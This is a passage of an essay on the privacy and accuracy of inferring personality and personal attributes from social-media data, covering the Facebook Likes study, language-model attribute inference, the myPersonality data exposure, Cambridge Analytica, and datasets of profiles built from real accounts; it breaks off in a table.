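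They concede that the right to privacy covers facts about a person's actions and history, but not other people's judgements of her character, such as whether she is wise or modest. On that basis, anybody may read Joan's comments and conclude that she is conscientious. A predicted questionnaire score is a harder case. Neuroticism questions are about people's own worries and moods, so a program that predicts Joan's score is estimating what she would report about her feelings, which is closer to Annabel's diagnosis than to an opinion of Joan's character.

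### What Facebook Likes revealed

The practical importance of the dispute depends on how much a program can find out. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) gave the best-known early answer in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They studied 58,466 American volunteers, recruited through the myPersonality app, who had shared their Facebook Likes (the pages and other items they had endorsed). At the time, anyone could see a user's Likes by default.

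The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and put a 1 wherever the person had clicked that Like. They compressed the columns into 100 summary dimensions, which capture Likes that tend to occur together, and used a simple statistical formula to predict each attribute from these dimensions. They tested the formula only on people whose data they had not used to fit it.

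For personality, predictions from Likes correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or less for the other three traits. Kosinski and colleagues noted that the openness prediction was nearly as good as giving people the test again, since scores from two sittings correlated at only 0.50. The Likes compared well partly because the test was weak. It had just 20 questions for all five traits, and two sittings of a Big Five test usually agree much more closely.

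Other attributes were easier to predict:

| Telling apart | Pairs sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| African American and white users | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Lesbian and straight women | 75% |
| Users whose parents had separated before they were 21 and users whose parents had not | 60% |

Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The program relied on popular Likes only weakly related to sexual orientation, such as Britney Spears. A visitor could hardly have inferred a user's orientation from reading one of these profiles, which supports the view that inference can create information the user never released.

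The 88% means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the program ranks them correctly 88% of the time. It does not mean that 88% of the men it picks out as gay are gay. The researchers labelled only 4.3% of the men as gay, based on whom they said they were interested in. Suppose the program scores 10,000 such men, and the scores of gay and straight men form two bell curves of equal width. A cut-off midway between the two averages would pick out about 340 of the 430 gay men and about 1,940 of the 9,570 straight men, so only about 15% of the men picked out would be gay.

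The volunteers had agreed to take part, but the program would work just as well on people who had not. Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies, governments or Facebook friends could make such predictions about large numbers of people without their noticing. Mühlhoff argues in *New article in Big Data & Society (open access)* that protection from these predictions should be a legal and moral good in its own right, because the predictions can be based on anonymous data from many other people.

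### What language models find in posts

Inferring traits from likes takes statistical analysis, but a language model can pick up clues in a comment much as a human reader would. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a nasty intersection, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

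Staab and colleagues used language models to infer eight attributes of 520 real Reddit users from their comments. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and worst on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). After a commercial anonymisation tool removed every place name it detected, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%.

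The researchers checked the guesses against their own answers, which they wrote after reading the same comments with the help of forum names and, for difficult cases, a search engine. They did not ask the 520 users whether the guesses were true. They scored the models only on answers they were at least "quite certain" of, and they took the comments from forums where people were likely to mention personal details. The 85.5% is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, and it would probably be lower for Reddit users in general.

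This supports the view that inference only finds what is already in the posts, since the human readers had reached the same conclusions. But the work has become faster and cheaper. The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labels, or 13 minutes per user, so labeling a dataset the size of PANDORA would take one person more than a year of full-time work. They estimate that a model does the job about 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost.

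Later studies also inferred personal attributes from public posts. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), researchers used a GPT-4-based program to profile real Reddit users and reported accuracies of 85% to 100%. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found that even simple classifiers could detect signs of legally protected characteristics in Reddit comments, although these signs were much easier to detect in some forums than in others. According to *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), larger models generally infer attributes better than smaller ones from the same family, but a newer model can outperform a larger one from another family.

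Photographs add further clues. For *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers invented more than 500 social-media users, generated posts and images for each, and had six models infer 12 attributes. With images, the best model scored 99.82 out of 100 on sex. Adding the images raised another model's score on appearance from 1.28 to 33.93. Two language models scored the answers, and posts generated to fit a list of attributes probably contain clearer clues than real ones.

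### Personality is harder to infer

Programs infer personality much less accurately than facts like these. GPT-4 reached an average correlation of only 0.31 from Facebook posts, and *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites another test, by Piastra and Catellani, in which ChatGPT reached about 0.25 to 0.40 from written texts. The model's stated confidence was a poor indicator of its accuracy, so a dataset builder could not simply keep the high-confidence scores.

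Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes a study of 600 Americans in which GPT-4 reached 0.44 to 0.45 from conversations designed to assess personality, and did worst with ordinary requests to an assistant.

Newer models may do better. Still, the results are hardly higher than those from Likes in 2013, so the posts themselves may partly limit accuracy. One sentence can reveal where Joan lives, but her neuroticism is a pattern across her whole life, most of which she never writes about. The questionnaire scores used to check a program's estimates also contain errors.

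Results for MBTI types are weak as well. For *Personality Profiling*, Watt, Mitchell and Tuke (2023) collected 68,958 Twitter users who had stated their type, and trained programs on the biographies, recent tweets and account details of those who met their criteria. The best program got the full four-letter type right for 20.95% of users. Random guessing would be right for 6.25%, but always guessing the most common letters would be right for 15.31%, so using the account data added less than six percentage points. Some of the program's inputs came from the raw text, which could include the type it was supposed to predict.

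### Right about groups, wrong about Joan

Predictions that correlate with real scores at 0.3 can be useful for studying a group but nearly useless for judging one person. Suppose the average neuroticism score is 50 and about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60. If a program with that correlation ranks Joan above about 84% of users, the best estimate of her real score is only 53, with a two-thirds chance that it lies between about 43 and 63. That range is barely narrower than the 40 to 60 range for a stranger, and there is a 38% chance that Joan is less neurotic than average.

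Across 1,000 people with the same prediction as Joan, individual errors mostly cancel out, so the group's real average should be close to 53. For 1,000 people the program places equally far below average, it should be close to 47. An advertiser who sends the first group a reassuring message and the second a daring one may sell more, without knowing whether the program was right about any particular person.

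A program whose trait estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with people's scores would put about 60% of all people on the correct side of the average, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At 0.48, the top of the range that Novikov and colleagues consider credible, it would be about 66%.

Averaging removes only random errors. Novikov and colleagues found signs that predicted traits correlate with each other more strongly than real ones do. In one study of software developers, two dimensions accounted for 72% of the variation in all five predicted traits. Programs also did worse on kinds of text they had not been trained on. If a program treats complaints about work as a sign of neuroticism, nurses who discuss difficult patients will look neurotic as a group, and adding more nurses to the dataset won't correct the error.

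### People who saw their own profile

In the survey that accompanied *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, 82.6% of 569 people were concerned about others using their public information for inference or profit. In *The Neighborhood*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM), Yu, Símon and Wilson looked at how people react when they see the result of being profiled.

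In one study, 262 people tried what appeared to be a new social network, where programs wrote all the other users' posts and replies. After at least five minutes of posting, liking and following, participants learned that a language model could infer personal traits from what they had just done. They could then choose whether to let GPT-4o write a report on their age, gender, region and personality. Forty-four of them, about one in six, did not agree to a report, which is a reason for dataset builders not to assume that nobody would mind.

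In the 218 reports, GPT-4o got gender right 78% of the time and age group 43% of the time, and it tended to guess too young. Participants judged the other guesses themselves. Some had typed their region into their profile, which made it easy to guess. Nobody took a personality questionnaire, so the personality ratings show only that participants thought the descriptions fit them, and people readily accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves.

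When the model was right, participants tended to write that they were surprised, impressed or intrigued. Some were "freaked out", and others were glad that it had described them well. When it was wrong, some said they had expected that, a few because they had deliberately entered false details. Several were pleased that it had underestimated their age.

Afterwards, 56.7% said they expected to think more carefully about what they do online, but Yu and colleagues did not check whether they did. The setting also partly explains the mild reactions, because the participants had agreed to the report and it had no consequences for them. Someone who learned that an employer had seen a similar report might react quite differently.

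### Whether right or wrong guesses do more harm

A correct guess can expose something a person has tried to hide. Kosinski and colleagues mention an American retailer that predicted from shopping records which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. Vouchers for maternity clothes could reveal a pregnancy to a woman's family, which could put her in danger if her relatives punish unmarried mothers. She can't take the information back, and she could hardly have prevented the guess, since she didn't know which purchases would reveal her pregnancy.

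A wrong guess can put people in the same danger if others believe it. In the calculation for Facebook Likes, most of the men picked out as gay were straight, and a government that persecutes gay men might not check whether a guess was right. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about people violates their right to privacy. If Mainz is right, people whom a program misjudges would have to object instead that others are treating them on the basis of a falsehood. They can refute it only if they know about the guess, and they may have to reveal the truth to do so. Joan, for instance, might have to show an employer a medical record.

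Language models infer facts such as home town, job or sex correctly often enough that exposure is the main worry. For personality, error is the more common problem, because a program with 60% accuracy misjudges 40% of people. Errors matter more when someone, such as an employer, makes decisions about individuals than when a researcher reports averages.

The weak results therefore don't help a builder who wants to score individual people. Scores too inaccurate to invade anyone's privacy are also too inaccurate to describe Joan, and the privacy objection would apply in full if they ever became accurate. A builder who reports only on groups can answer the objections about privacy and accuracy more easily, as long as the errors cancel out. A questionnaire still gives a more accurate individual score than anything researchers have drawn from posts, and Joan would have to agree to fill it in.

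## What became of data that people had agreed to share

People who fill in a questionnaire and let a researcher keep their posts base that decision on what the researcher tells them, but others may later receive copies of the data. This happened in two Facebook projects run by academics who worked at the University of Cambridge. In the first, myPersonality, the academics asked users for permission and passed the data to other academics. In the second, a different Cambridge academic gathered data with a misleading quiz and sold it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. People often confuse the two projects, but they used different apps and had different rules.

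| | myPersonality | The app behind Cambridge Analytica |
|---|---|---|
| Years of collection | 2007 to 2012 | 2014 to 2015 |
| Quiz takers | About 6 million | About 300,000 worldwide |
| What they got in return | Their personality scores | A small payment |
| Data about their friends | None | Collected unless privacy settings blocked it |
| Who received the data | More than 280 registered researchers | Cambridge Analytica, its British affiliate and a few others |

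### What myPersonality's users agreed to

David Stillwell built the myPersonality app in 2007. He meant to share it with his 50 Facebook friends, but they passed it on, and soon thousands of people were taking the test every day. Michal Kosinski joined him in 2009. Six million people had taken a questionnaire by the time the two closed the app in 2012, according to their *myPersonality Project website* (Stillwell and Kosinski, 2015, updated 2018).

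Users could take the test without sharing their Facebook data. To donate it, they had to accept a consent statement and then confirm their choice in a Facebook pop-up window. About 40%, or some 2.4 million people, did so. This comes close to informed consent, because users were told what the data was for and could refuse and still get their scores.

Stillwell told Gizmodo that past users could delete their data through the app until the team disabled it in 2017. After that, they could not remove their records, which no longer carried names. Stillwell described this as normal research practice and said that nobody could use anonymised records to contact or affect the person concerned.

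### The exposed login

Stillwell and Kosinski gave other scholars anonymised data for non-commercial academic research. SC Magazine reported in *Intimate data from 3 million Facebook myPersonality app users left exposed* that more than 280 people from nearly 150 institutions, including researchers at Facebook and Google, registered for access. They published over 100 papers. Someone who took the quiz in 2008 had agreed to academic research but could not have known which teams would carry it out.

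One of these researchers, a professor at an American university, put a username and password for the database in a file for students on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone on the internet could read the file for four years. *New Scientist* revealed the exposure in May 2018. The database held details such as age, gender and relationship status for 4.3 million users, personality scores for 3.1 million, and status updates from more than 150,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Data on 3.1 Million Facebook Users Exposed Through App*.

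The names had been removed, but the reporters thought an outsider could re-identify many users fairly easily. That is plausible, given how few details Sweeney needed to single out most Americans, and it undermines Stillwell's assurance that the records could not affect anyone. *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, reached no conclusion on this point. In November 2018 the office was still examining how well the team had anonymised the data.

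Stillwell and Kosinski closed the professor's account when they learned of the file in April 2018. They say nothing else like it happened in nine years of sharing the data. They also stopped sharing it with anyone that month, because vetting projects, answering inquiries and complying with regulations had become too much work for two people.

### Facebook's ban

Facebook suspended the app on 7 April 2018, soon after the news about Cambridge Analytica, and banned it in August. Archibong (2018), in *An Update on Our App Investigation*, explained on Facebook's behalf that the app's makers had not agreed to an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place". Facebook promised to notify about four million people that their data might have been misused.

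Stillwell replied that users had "explicitly and repeatedly" given all necessary consents (Fleishman, 2018, *Facebook Bans Second App Ever Over Privacy Issues as Cambridge Analytica Fallout*). He told the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity that he had never refused an audit and was still willing to give Facebook any information it was entitled to.

Stillwell could be right about the consents and Facebook about the protections, because users' agreement to share their data could not ensure that a professor on another continent kept a password secure. Facebook's ban did not protect users either, since it closed an app that had been out of use for six years and did not affect the copies that researchers held.

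The two sides also disagree about commercial use. Stillwell and Kosinski say that they never shared any user's data for a commercial purpose. Gizmodo found that the project's page listed uses such as personalising Hilton's apps and recommending jobs. Both accounts can be true if companies used a model built from the data without receiving the data itself. The Psychometrics Centre, the Cambridge research group where both men worked, offered organisations such a prediction tool. One condition for using it, given in the centre's *Statement on politics*, is that nobody should have predictions made about them without their informed consent. This condition does not give the people whose data trained the model a say in how it is used.

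### The 250 users whose data stayed public

In 2013 a small part of the dataset went to researchers for a workshop on recognising personality from text. It contains Facebook posts by 250 users, their Big Five scores, and measures of their friendship networks. Novikov and colleagues found that it was the most reused dataset in the papers they reviewed, used in almost 30 studies.

In *Self-adaptive Privacy Concern Detection for User-generated Content*, Vu and Jiang (2018) used the shared data to estimate how much privacy protection each person would want, so that a system could add more random noise to the data of those who worry most. They had no record of what the 250 users thought about privacy and did not ask them. Instead, they inferred each user's level of concern from their traits, using earlier findings that neurotic people worry more and extraverts less. They classed 29 people as having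 high concern, 212 as medium and 9 as low.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues used data from 125 of these 250 people in their November 2026 test of digital twins, more than 14 years after the app closed. They note that the full dataset was withdrawn around 2018 over privacy concerns, but they could still download this part from GitHub. One of the four language models they tested was GPT-4, which runs only on company servers, so testing it meant sending the posts to a company.

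The 250 users had agreed to research, and a test of digital twins is research, but people who took a Facebook quiz before 2012 could hardly have expected a program to try to answer questions in their place. Their loss of control over the data is more serious than the change of purpose. Until 2017, users could withdraw from the original database, but this did not remove their data from copies that strangers had already made.

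### How Cambridge Analytica got its data

Cambridge Analytica wanted to sell American political campaigns a way of targeting voters by personality. By early 2014 it had learned of the University of Cambridge research that predicted traits from Facebook Likes, and its staff approached the academics. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer there, introduced them to Stillwell. In his *Written evidence* to the UK Parliament, Kogan recalls that Stillwell considered the offer for a few months, then declined to hand over the myPersonality data because he had told users it was for academic purposes.

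Kogan adds that he, Stillwell and Kosinski then proposed making personality predictions for the company instead. In an email that Gizmodo quotes, he blames a dispute over money for ending that plan. The Psychometrics Centre denies that it ever worked with the company, and Kogan had reasons to spread the responsibility. All of them agree that the company did not get the myPersonality data.

Kogan offered to collect new data. Facebook was about to stop new apps from collecting data about users' friends, but existing apps, including his, would keep that access for another year. In May 2014 Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research, and in June it signed a contract with SCL Elections, the British affiliate that acted for Cambridge Analytica.

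The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later described what happened to the data. Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* treats the FTC staff's allegations as established facts because Cambridge Analytica did not contest the case. British investigators, who seized the company's computers, found much the same.

Kogan renamed his app and changed its terms. A survey company then recruited Americans to answer questions about their personality and politics, and paid them a few dollars at most. After the questions, the app asked for access to their Facebook accounts, which half of the participants initially refused. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica therefore added a promise that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each person's Facebook ID, which leads to their profile.

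Between 250,000 and 270,000 people in the United States gave the app access to their data. The app also collected the names, birthdates, locations and Likes of 50 to 65 million of their friends, roughly 200 for each quiz taker. It could not collect a friend's Likes if that friend's privacy settings prevented it.

Kogan got the trait scores by training a program to predict quiz takers' answers from their Likes. He could then score their friends, who had not taken the quiz. He generally trusted a score only if the person had liked at least ten public pages.

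Kogan's company matched the people it had scored to American voter records by name, date of birth and location, and passed the results to SCL. The first contract covered 11 states, and a second in January 2015 added the other 39. That spring SCL also obtained the Facebook data that Kogan had used to train his program. The matched records eventually covered about 30 million voters. Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid over $500,000 for the surveys and analysis.

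### What the regulators found

The ICO concluded that neither the quiz takers nor their friends had given valid consent. Nobody had told them that their data would go to Cambridge Analytica, or that the company would use it to infer their political opinions. The ICO would have fined the company substantially, but it had gone into administration. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the legal maximum at the time, for failing to protect its users' data.

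In November 2019 the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the quiz takers. It ordered the company to delete the data and everything derived from it, including algorithms and equations, and barred the company from using, selling or benefiting from any of this material. Kogan and Alexander Nix, the company's chief executive, had already settled with the FTC and agreed to the same deletion requirement.

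The order to delete models as well as data solves a problem that the myPersonality case left unresolved. A trained model can still score people after its owner deletes all the data it learned from, so an order covering only the data would have let Cambridge Analytica keep the models it had paid for.

Orders to delete data are hard to enforce. Facebook demanded deletion in December 2015, and in April 2017 Nix signed a certificate that all the data had gone. According to the ICO's closing letter to Parliament (2020), staff had searched the servers by keyword in early 2016 and ran further deletion scripts around the time he signed. Their emails show they were still trying to work out whether they had deleted everything.

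Investigators later found data in several people's Gmail accounts and on servers, though they could not always tell whether it came from Kogan's app. Kogan had also shared some of the data or models with another company, Eunoia Technologies, and with the universities of Cambridge and Toronto. The ICO asked the holders it contacted to certify that they had deleted their data. When the FTC issued its order, other people or organisations still had the data or models based on it.

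### Whether the targeting worked

Cambridge Analytica claimed to hold 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The company relied on free, widely used analysis software. Its models predicted some attributes of the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate on anyone else. The company's own staff doubted the models. Kogan said the data was "just not that accurate at the individual level", as quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cambridge Analytica Scandal Casts Spotlight on Psychographics*. The original Likes study also gave little reason to expect accurate scores for individuals.

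The ICO suspected that the 2016 US presidential campaign had used some of the data, but it could not establish which data, if any, had gone into a particular part of a campaign. Without that information, nobody can measure an effect on votes. The ICO found that Kogan's data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because he had shared only data about American voters with the company. Stillwell thought it very unlikely that such targeting had influenced Donald Trump's election.

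The best evidence that targeting by personality can work is an advertising experiment that Stillwell, Kosinski and two co-authors published in 2017. They used Likes to find more and less extraverted women on Facebook and showed them beauty advertisements that either suited their personality or did not. The matched advertisements brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than the mismatched ones.

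The campaign reached 3,129,993 people, of whom 390 bought something. If half the people reached saw each kind of advertisement, a 50% gain would mean about 234 purchases instead of 156, or about one extra sale for every 20,000 people who saw a matching advertisement. That may be worthwhile for a shop. The experiment concerned cosmetics, and changing someone's vote is probably harder. A similar gain could still matter in a very close election, which is one reason not to treat the weak evidence on Cambridge Analytica as proof that the method is harmless.

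### Access agreements and expiry dates

The usual safeguard is an agreement in which researchers promise to protect the data, use it only for certain purposes and not pass it on. Everyone who used the myPersonality data accepted such terms, but one professor broke them and nobody noticed for four years.

A group that large is likely to include someone careless. If each of 280 people had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing a login in a given year, there would be about a 24% chance that at least one of them did. An agreement lets the data's owner act against the person responsible, but only after the owner learns of the exposure.

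An agreement to share data also depends on the honesty of the people who receive it. Kogan and his students had access to the myPersonality data for academic projects in 2013 and 2014. Stillwell and Kosinski say Kogan assured the university that he had deleted the data and had never used it in his work for SCL. That may be true, but they give no evidence for it beyond his word.

After auditing the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) made 42 recommendations. Its criticisms included that the university had no overall policy on access to data and that there were problems establishing who had seen the personal data in the centre's projects. The university therefore could not easily have made a complete list of recipients, which is the least a dataset's builder needs to enforce an agreement with them.

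Expiry dates on logins would help. If the professor's account had lapsed after a year, the password on GitHub would have stopped working three years earlier. For a downloaded file, an expiry date is only an instruction to delete it, which the recipient can ignore. Deleting every copy would also stop others from repeating Stillwell and Kosinski's analyses, which was part of the reason they shared the data.

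### Deletion duties that travel with the data

A stronger rule would require everyone who receives the data to delete it on request, along with any models built from it, and to impose the same duty on anyone they pass it to. The FTC order partly does this. It applies to Cambridge Analytica's successors, and to employees and others who work with them and know of the order, but not to an unconnected person who has a copy on a home computer.

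The Nix certificate shows that a signature proves little. The ICO needed search warrants and years of work on 700 terabytes of material to learn what had happened to the data, and no university could do that for each of its research partners. A duty that passes to each recipient of the data would therefore work best among institutions that keep records and care about their reputation. It would at least have given them a reason to stop using the public myPersonality file, which researchers could otherwise treat as free for anyone to analyse.

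When a participant withdraws, people who hold copies of the dataset can delete her record only if they know which one is hers. The dataset's builder could give her a random code when she joins and attach it to her record, so that she could quote it years later without giving her name. But the code would have to stay in every copy, and the builder would have to keep a way of reaching every holder.

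### Analysis on a host's server

The safest arrangement is to keep the data with one host, which runs researchers' programs and returns only the results. A leaked password might let a stranger run analyses until the host noticed, but not copy millions of records. The host could also delete a person's record for all researchers at once.

Much personality research could work this way. Di Cursi and colleagues ran three of their four models on open software that a host could install, and they mainly needed the average errors. They could not have tested GPT-4 without sending the posts to an outside company. The host would also have to check that the results revealed nothing about individuals.

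The drawbacks are the staffing cost and the host's power to refuse studies it dislikes. Two academics could not keep up with the paperwork for myPersonality, and a secure server needs permanent staff. After the scandal, Facebook restricted outside programs' access to its data and announced a research scheme overseen by a hand-picked group of scholars. *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted* objects that such restrictions mostly hurt independent research in the public interest, including work critical of Facebook. A university archive would have less reason than Facebook to block critical work, but it would need long-term funding.

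## Profiles built from real accounts and filled in with invented details

A part-invented profile starts from one real person's data and adds or replaces details. For example, in the life story that a model wrote from Joan's comments, her name is Claire and she has an invented childhood and divorce.

Some invented details are accidental, because a model asked for a full life story will supply a childhood even if the posts never mention one. Builders also deliberately tell models to replace names and addresses with false ones to hide the author, and a few have models move the person to another country.

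### Why builders start from real accounts

People that language models invent from scratch tend to be too cheerful and too alike, and using real accounts adds some of the missing variety. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) measured how much real accounts help. They took 5,000 profiles from each of several published collections and had three language models answer a 50-question Big Five personality test as each person. The researchers then compared the answers with those of about a million people who had taken the test online, and averaged four measures of the mismatch, where 0 means a perfect match.

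NVIDIA's census-based profiles scored 0.417 and Persona Hub's scored 0.453. Profiles that the researchers wrote from real accounts scored 0.264, or 0.186 after they selected those whose answers best matched the human ones. The million test-takers chose to take an English-language personality test online, so they may resemble bloggers and Reddit users more than they resemble the general public. If so, the comparison would favor the profiles from real accounts.

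A stronger model reduces the problem with invented profiles but doesn't remove it. When GPT-5.5 answered the test in place of an older model, the mismatch for NVIDIA's profiles shrank by 6% to 19%, depending on the measure.

Real posts also seem to make a life story more coherent. Rahimzadeh and colleagues had a language model look for contradictions in SYNTHIA's stories, such as a narrator born into a wealthy family whose parents need help with living expenses. It found contradictions in 18% of them and in 63% of stories that another model wrote without any posts. Its judgments matched those of human readers only 69% of the time, so these figures are rough, but the difference is large.

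### SYNTHIA's life stories

SYNTHIA, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is the clearest example of the method. Its builders filtered Bluesky accounts, deleted names and contact details, and left out replies and reposts. The average user had about 235 posts left, totaling some 3,500 words. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, condensed each user's posts into a first-person story of about 310 words.

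The paper prints one story beside fragments of the posts behind it. The user had written about art, a cat, rejection emails and a tarot deck that someone had given them. In the story, the narrator discovers the deck instead, and the rejection emails become setbacks on the way to success as an artist. The narrator also finds a local art scene that none of the printed posts mentions. A friend of the user might well recognise the story and come to believe several false things about them. The fragments are also a risk, since a reader could search for them.

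The builders released the stories along with a record of who follows whom. After they removed people with no connections, this network had 2,053 members and 26,467 follows, all copied from the real accounts. They left out protected and deleted accounts. They allow only research use and promise to remove entries if privacy concerns arise. As with PANDORA, that promise helps only people who know about the dataset.

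### Counting the supported claims

Rahimzadeh and colleagues also measured how closely the stories follow the posts. They split each story into single claims, such as "I have a cat", and searched the user's history for the posts most relevant to each one. A language model then labelled the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and the researchers checked its output by hand and corrected mistakes. A story's faithfulness is

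F = S ÷ N

where S is the number of supported claims and N is the number of all claims. The remaining share, (C + U) ÷ N, counts the contradicted claims C together with the unverifiable ones U. The researchers call this the hallucination rate.

They did this for 250 stories, grouped by how many posts the model had read:

| Posts behind the story | Faithfulness | Supported claims in a 20-claim story | Other claims |
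|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 57.6% | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 20 to 50 | 62.4% | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 to 100 | 70.8% | 14.2 | 5.8 |
| 100 to 200 | 75.2% | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| More than 200 | 75.3% | 15.1 | 4.9 |

If Joan had written only 15 comments, they would typically support 11 or 12 of the claims in a 20-claim story, leaving 8 or 9 unsupported. With all 600 of her comments, about 15 claims would be supported and 5 would not. Most SYNTHIA stories probably belong near the bottom of the table, because the builders dropped accounts with fewer than 100 posts.

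Beyond about 100 posts, extra material hardly helps, possibly because the model is asked for a comprehensive backstory. People seldom post about their whole lives, so the model still has to make up a beginning and some turning points.

An unsupported claim may still be true. The claim that Claire is divorced counts against the story's faithfulness because Joan's comments never mention a divorce, but Joan may be divorced. If two of the five unsupported claims were true, 17 of the 20 would fit her. The paper does not report how many claims the posts contradict and how many they merely fail to confirm, so readers cannot tell how often the invented details are wrong. Supported claims can also be false, since people joke and exaggerate online. The formula measures agreement with the posts, which is only a rough guide to how well the story describes the person.

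### False names on real summaries

*HumanLLM*, a project to train language models to imitate individual people, adds false details much earlier, to the source text before any profile is written. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from about 708 million texts on Reddit, Twitter, Blogger and Amazon. A language model cleaned the ones they kept and replaced private information, such as home addresses and ID numbers, "with fictitious data".

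The researchers kept only texts that passed a quality check, which favoured detailed personal experiences and inner thoughts. For each user, a model then wrote a short description, a longer profile, stories about important events in their life and a summary of their writing style. One description printed in the paper includes a user's age, occupation, deaths in the family and a relative's illness.

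Lei and colleagues noticed that some profiles described experiences the user had never had. They had a second model score every profile against the user's original texts and discarded the low-scoring ones, which removed about 30% of users and left 282,429. Graduate students outside the team then rated 120 samples of the training data. The average rating was 4.65 out of 5, where 5 meant that the model had made nothing up. The filtering improves the data, but it also means that the remaining profiles match real people more closely.

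At least one later project lists the data among its datasets. *OdysSim* (2026), which trains models to simulate human behaviour, marks them as an "internal release".

Hu and colleagues followed HumanLLM's process for the Reddit, Twitter and blog texts and produced 160,409 profiles. Each is a third-person paragraph of at most 100 words. The prompt allowed the model to mention details such as age, job, location and marital status only when the posts supported them, and to write no profile if the posts contained too little information. Some people may appear more than once, because 30,738 of the profiles come from a blog collection with just over 19,000 authors.

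The researchers then had GPT-4o search the profiles for full names, street addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and bank details. It found none in 99.31% of them. In the other profiles, about 1,100, it replaced the identifying details with "realistic but fictitious values". One profile described a British mother in her mid-to-late twenties who lived with her husband, "Mr. Spid", and their small daughter. In the new version, the husband is Tom Ridley and the daughter is Lila Ridley, but the mother's age, nationality, love of music and sarcastic humour are unchanged.

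Five people checked every rewritten profile and found that all the flagged details were gone. The paper doesn't report a similar check of the profiles that GPT-4o had passed. The replacement helps, because an unusual nickname could lead straight to the mother's blog. But the new name may also point to someone else, as there are surely real people called Tom Ridley.

Apart from the names, hardly anything in these profiles is invented. Four annotators compared 210 profiles with the posts behind them and judged 208 faithful. That result can't be compared with SYNTHIA's 75%, because the annotators scored each profile as a whole and accepted minor omissions, whereas Rahimzadeh and colleagues counted claims. Still, a short summary that can leave things out should contain less invention than a life story that has to be complete.

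The instructions also told GPT-4o not to change cities or nationalities. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) studies how AI agents can identify someone from details that identify nobody on their own. Profiles like these consist of such details.

When Hu and colleagues need people from a particular group, such as American teenagers or residents of Germany, they go further and have a model rewrite a profile that roughly fits. In one example, a young woman in a Canadian town who exercises every morning despite occasional injuries becomes Alex, a 16-year-old Californian on her school's track team. Nobody could trace Alex back to the Canadian. In another, a married 25-year-old saving for a house becomes Markus from Munich, who has the same age, marital status and savings goal, and a similar income in euros.

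The researchers have asked an ethics board to review the datasets they derived from the profiles, and will release the datasets only as the review allows. They plan to publish their code and links to the original posts whatever the board decides. Anyone with enough computing power could use these to produce much the same profiles without waiting for the board.

### Whether anyone could find the source

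Neither the SYNTHIA paper nor Hu and colleagues report trying to trace finished profiles back to the accounts behind them, so the evidence on whether this can be done is indirect.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues tested whether SYNTHIA's stories reflect the real social network by training a program to read two stories and predict whether the first person follows the second on Bluesky. The program was right 72% of the time. The published scores imply that about half of the test pairs were real follows, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

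This is a much weaker way of finding anybody than it sounds, because fewer than 2% of the program's reports would be right in the released network. The program detected 70% of real follows but also wrongly reported a follow in about 27% of the other pairs, and only about one in 160 possible follows in the network exists. Out of 16,000 pairs, it would correctly report 70 of the 100 real follows and wrongly report a follow in about 4,300 of the other 15,900.

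SYNTHIA's builders published the real follows, so an outsider doesn't need to predict them. Narayanan and Shmatikov's work on Twitter and Flickr showed that the pattern of follows alone can identify accounts. This should be harder with SYNTHIA's small sample, which leaves out most of each person's connections.

When the program read extracts from the users' real posts, cut to the same length as the stories, it was right only 68% to 69% of the time. Among people in one closely connected community, it was right 59% of the time with the stories and 54% to 55% with the extracts. The stories contain invented details, yet they were a better guide to a person's connections than the same amount of that person's writing. A summary leaves out trivial posts and keeps what is characteristic. But much of what it keeps may be interests shared with others, which would place someone in a group of artists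 without showing which artist they are.

Tari and Iamnitchi (2026), in *Measuring Privacy vs. Fidelity in Synthetic Social Media Datasets*, ran a tracing attack on invented posts rather than profiles. They used more than 116,000 Instagram posts in Dutch and English by 132 Dutch influencers. They set aside 1,216 posts and trained a program on the rest to recognise each author's writing. The program named the right author for 81% of the real posts it had not seen.

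Three language models then wrote new versions of the sample in two ways. In one, the model read some real posts and wrote new ones with similar content and style. In the other, it rewrote posts in the manner of a famous 20th-century author such as Ernest Hemingway or Virginia Woolf, which the researchers hoped would hide the influencer's own style. The program then tried to name the influencer behind each new post:

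| Model that wrote the posts | Imitation of real posts | Rewriting in a famous author's style |
|---|---|---|
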